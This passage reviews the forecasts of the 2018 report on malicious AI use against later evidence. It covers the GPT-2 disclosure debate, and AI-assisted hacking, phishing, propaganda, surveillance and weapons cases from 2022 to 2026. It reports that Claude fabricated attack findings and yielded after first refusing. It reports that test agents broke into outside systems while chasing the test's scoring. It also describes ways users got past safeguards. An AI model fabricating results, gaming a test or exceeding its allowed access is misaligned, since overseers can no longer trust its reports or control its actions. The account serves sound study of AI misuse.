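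There are at least three possible explanations for the lack of observed misuse. The delay may have worked, the model may never have been very useful to criminals, or OpenAI may have failed to notice misuse that occurred. No comparison case exists to distinguish between them. OpenAI also found it hard to coordinate with other laboratories. It had not known how quickly they could build a similar model, and it was largely unable to find out how far they had got. Without that information, a laboratory cannot tell how much time it gains by holding back a model.

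### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The GPT-2 dispute involved disagreements about both facts and values. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research*, cited the 2018 report as an example of growing concern about misuse. They acknowledged that openness spreads the benefits of research and lets scientists build on one another's work, but noted that biology and other parts of computer science had also had to manage dual-use research. They explained that people could reach different conclusions about publishing because they held different beliefs about the risks or weighed the values at stake differently.

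Much of the factual disagreement was about computer security. Brundage and colleagues had recommended borrowing from that field, and had in mind its cautious practice of giving companies time to fix a flaw before researchers publish it. But many in the field have long argued for prompt and full disclosure, because they think secrecy leaves defenders ignorant and lets companies ignore their flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observed in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that OpenAI's critics took up this argument for disclosure.

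The developers of Grover, a language model from the University of Washington, built it to write fake news because they thought defenders should study what a propagandist could do. Shevlane and Dafoe used this as an example of reasoning borrowed from computer security. The developers found that Grover was also the best tool for detecting its own articles, telling them apart from human-written news with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best alternative. On this evidence, publishing the generator also gives defenders a detector. But the result is a weaker guide to other models, which a propagandist could use instead.

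Dafoe had co-written the 2018 report, but in a paper with Shevlane he questioned how far the report's main analogy applied. Any publication can help both attackers and defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe asked what decides which side gains more. The attackers' gain depends on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The defenders' gain depends on whether a solution exists, whether publication helps people find it, and how easily it can spread.

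Disclosing a software flaw often favors defenders, because most of the damage happens before people install a patch. A model that writes convincing lies exploits human gullibility, which no patch can fix. Detectors help only where platforms use them, and developers have to update them as generators improve. The lack of a patch also makes the cautious tradition harder to copy. A researcher who reports a software flaw can wait to publish until the company has fixed it, but one who withholds a language model has no comparable point at which to release it.

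Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in computer security. They left out the wider effects of openness, most of which they thought beneficial, so they did not conclude that AI researchers should publish less overall. They also warned against applying the lessons of any single field directly to AI. Their argument is strongest for misuse that works by deceiving people, and weaker for automated hacking, where defenders can use the same tools.

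Many researchers accepted at least the mildest of the report's three mechanisms. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, most respondents agreed that research institutions should review work for potential harms before publication. Support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety or gave it higher priority. Those who supported review did not necessarily support withholding results.

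### Early use in policy

Within weeks of the report's publication, the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence cited it in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (April 2018). The committee recommended that funders require applicants for AI research grants to explain how others might misuse their work and how they would prevent it. This resembles the report's second recommendation but goes further by making the explanation a condition of funding. The committee had been gathering evidence since 2017, so the idea may not have come from the report.

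In November 2020 Europol, the UN crime research institute UNICRI and the security company Trend Micro published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. Like the 2018 report, it described digital, physical and political threats. The shared categories suggest that the 2018 report had given people working on AI crime a common vocabulary, but they are weak evidence that it influenced what police forces did.

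The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, issued *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in May 2021. It advised researchers to discuss possible harms in their papers, conferences to consider those harms when reviewing submissions, and research leaders to look for them early in a project. This advice was close to pre-publication risk assessment but was voluntary.

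## AI misuse and the policies against it, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months before the end of the five-year period that Brundage and colleagues had considered. Most of the detailed evidence of AI misuse is more recent, and much of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies ban accounts for misuse and publish descriptions of selected cases.

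### Attacks on computers

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting a weakness, which stolen passwords to use and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person then reviewed the results for 5 to 20 minutes.

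Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the group had to check Claude's claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Within a year, far less experienced attackers were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, and its AI agents kept looking for unknown flaws in security products while its members were away. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had forecast both more attacks by less skilled people and faster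 discovery of flaws. None of the attacks needed a technique new to defenders, and people still chose the targets and turned stolen data into money. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also predicted that chatbots would win people's trust in long conversations. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was running more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio hired people for the live video calls, which Claude could not make.

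Two controlled trials of spear phishing give some idea of how well AI-written messages work compared with human-written ones, which cases like these don't show. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports a trial with 101 people, recruited mostly around universities. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, with 7,741 recipients, that formed part of a university's security training. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked the link.

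| Type of email | Trial with 101 people | Trial with 7,741 people |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Tailored by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |

In the smaller trial, AI did about as well as human experts, but it had an advantage. It searched the web and wrote a separate email for each recipient, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group of about 25. In the larger trial, the human writers tailored each message to its recipient and did more than twice as well as the AI.

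Czybik and colleagues put the cost of an AI-tailored email at about three cents, so 1,000 of them would cost $30 and produce about 100 clicks. A person who needs 34 minutes per email, as in the smaller trial, would take nearly 570 hours to write 1,000, which would produce about 242 clicks. The lower cost of the AI emails supports Brundage's 2018 argument that software can be dangerous even if it performs worse than a person. Neither trial measured how many clicks would have led to a stolen password or lost money.

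### Propaganda and surveillance

AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but there is little sign that it has made propaganda more persuasive. Anthropic described nine influence operations, which are covert, organised attempts to sway public opinion. In one, a French advertising agency filled about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles attracted little response. The operations that reached the most real people used state media, including a radio station in the Central African Republic.

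None of the networks in an early OpenAI report had drawn much real interaction either, The Decoder noted. OpenAI later found that a campaign's impact depended more on the reach and coordination of its accounts than on AI-generated content, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. Early bans partly explain the low engagement, since Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience.

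At least one recent campaign, a Russian one, did better. OpenAI, which described it in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026), placed it in the fifth of six categories of impact, the first time it had disrupted an operation at that level. The Russians controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published was the employees' own research, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but mostly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). So AI seems to have written only a small part of what the campaign showed the public. OpenAI's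 report also covered an Iranian operation, which used seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

The surveillance forecast by Brundage and colleagues has held up better. They predicted that AI would make up for authoritarian governments' shortage of analysts. According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit for monitoring religious groups had once needed many teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant, a single office produced thousands of investigations a month.

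In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system can compile a file on any phone number without a court order, though Malian law requires one for some records. Another case closely resembles the report's story about Avinash. A user linked to a Chinese police academy asked for a report on threats to "stability". Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to be put under "control", which could mean interrogation or close monitoring. Anthropic could see what these users built and wrote, but little of what officials then did to the people concerned.

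### Drones and other weapons

The forecasts about physical attacks have the weakest support. The ISIS drones of 2016 and 2017 had human pilots, and none of Anthropic's weapons cases involves a non-state group attacking anyone with autonomous weapons.

In May 2026 a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, began using Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic did not report that any of the drones had flown. A group in northern Yemen got further and test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

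Both groups already had hardware and expertise, which fits the observation in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" that algorithms spread faster than hardware. But an AI company sees only the code that people write with its own models, and these few cases cannot rule out an autonomous attack elsewhere.

### The limits of company reports

OpenAI and Anthropic can describe only the misuse they detect. Anthropic also chose its cases for being notable and new, and said they were not typical. Nobody can tell from the published cases how common misuse is or whether it is increasing. A rise in reported cases could come from more misuse or better detection.

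Each company also sees only part of an operation. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that the groups OpenAI caught had typically planned with ChatGPT and then switched to other models. Czybik and colleagues used only models that ran on their own computers, so a criminal who copied their method would not appear in any company's report.

The companies also have an interest in seeming vigilant. WDBO, an American broadcaster, pointed out that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its 2026 report. But Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards had failed in several cases, which it had no obvious commercial reason to do.

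### What the 2018 report underplayed

None of the 2018 report's scenarios is biological. By 2026 Anthropic considered biological misuse one of the most serious risks of its strongest models. It described five cases in which scientists had got around its controls to use Claude for research on toxins or viruses, including bird flu. This research could also help someone make a weapon, but Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, so the cases are better evidence of dual use than of malicious use.

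This omission is partly excusable because the report looked only five years ahead. Anthropic judged that even its 2025 models were well short of being able to help an expert with dangerous biological work, though it could no longer say this of its newest models. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters had restricted the researcher to its weakest models, which the company estimated gave limited help.

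"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" treated sexual deepfakes mainly as a threat to trust in video, which is less excusable because they already existed when it was published. Lawmakers have since treated the person in the picture as the victim. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

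A different kind of incident became prominent in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had taken part and concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test awarded points. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

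These incidents do not meet the 2018 definition of malicious use, which requires an attacker who intends harm. The companies were testing their own models and did not intend to harm the outsiders whose systems the agents entered. The break-ins are therefore not evidence for or against the forecasts, even if the victims had to respond much as they would to a criminal.

### Central access and its weaknesses

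Central access spread more widely than the report's other two ways of limiting what is shared. In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through its own servers. It said selling access would help pay for its research, and that it could respond to misuse more easily than if it published the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer their strongest models this way.

Brundage, Clark and Amodei all worked at OpenAI in 2020, so the report may have influenced that decision. Their working there is far from proof, because central access was older than the report and OpenAI's wish to charge customers would explain the choice well enough.

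A company that controls access to its model can act against misuse in two main ways. Automatic filters check requests and block some, and investigators look for suspicious patterns across accounts. When Anthropic's investigators find an operation, they ban its accounts, adjust the filters and often warn other companies and the authorities.

Determined users get around all of these measures. Anthropic banned a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and its operator was back within days. One Iranian user was refused on nine out of ten openly malicious requests but had more success after splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. The Malian consultant lost his account, but the surveillance system was already installed and ran on local models. The lone activist worked for a month with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence"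 suggested that charging for each use might raise attackers' costs, but when attackers steal access, someone else pays.

*Open-weight models* weaken central access further. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters and run it privately, so the developer cannot monitor its users or ban them. This freedom also benefits independent researchers, and open-weight models reduce the concentration of power that worried some participants in the Oxford workshop. Czybik and colleagues built their phishing system from open-weight models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. When Claude refused requests from the covert service for virologists, the service passed them to a more permissive model. A provider's strict policies therefore protect the public only to the extent that its model can do things the alternatives can't.

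That lead shrinks when a competitor copies the model. One way to do this is *distillation*, training a second model to imitate the answers of the first, which is related to the model extraction that the 2018 report foresaw. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a campaign by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which used material from the campaign to train its Qwen models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object, but copying may also endanger the public. A copy does not inherit the original model's safeguards, and Anthropic's own experiments suggest that it can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects.

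### Limits on releasing the strongest models

In 2026 AI companies also began to hold back whole models. Anthropic did not release its Mythos models to the general public. It concluded from its biology cases that it could safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. In November Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

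These measures resemble the report's proposal to share hazardous capabilities only with trusted organisations. Some researchers have also restricted access on a small scale. For example, the code for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2025) is available only to official security institutions and academic collaborators, under confidentiality agreements. Computer security had traditions of limited disclosure long before 2018, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the idea came from the report.

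A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement under which officials could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

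Government access before release partly resembles pre-publication risk assessment, but Brundage and colleagues had mostly imagined that researchers and their institutions would judge their own work. The similarity alone is not evidence that the report influenced the order.

### The authors' later roles

Several people who wrote the report later held influential positions. Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), and Clark is another of its founders. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, and Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind.

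Amodei, a co-author of the report, now runs a company that restricts access to its models and publishes accounts of their misuse. This makes him the most direct link between the report and current policy. In November 2026 he also proposed laws for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It is hard to say how much any of this owes to the report, because by then he had spent years running a company that dealt with actual misuse.

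Bobby Filar, another co-author, lists the 2018 report as "foundational" on his website. The one-sentence entry does not revisit the report's forecasts.
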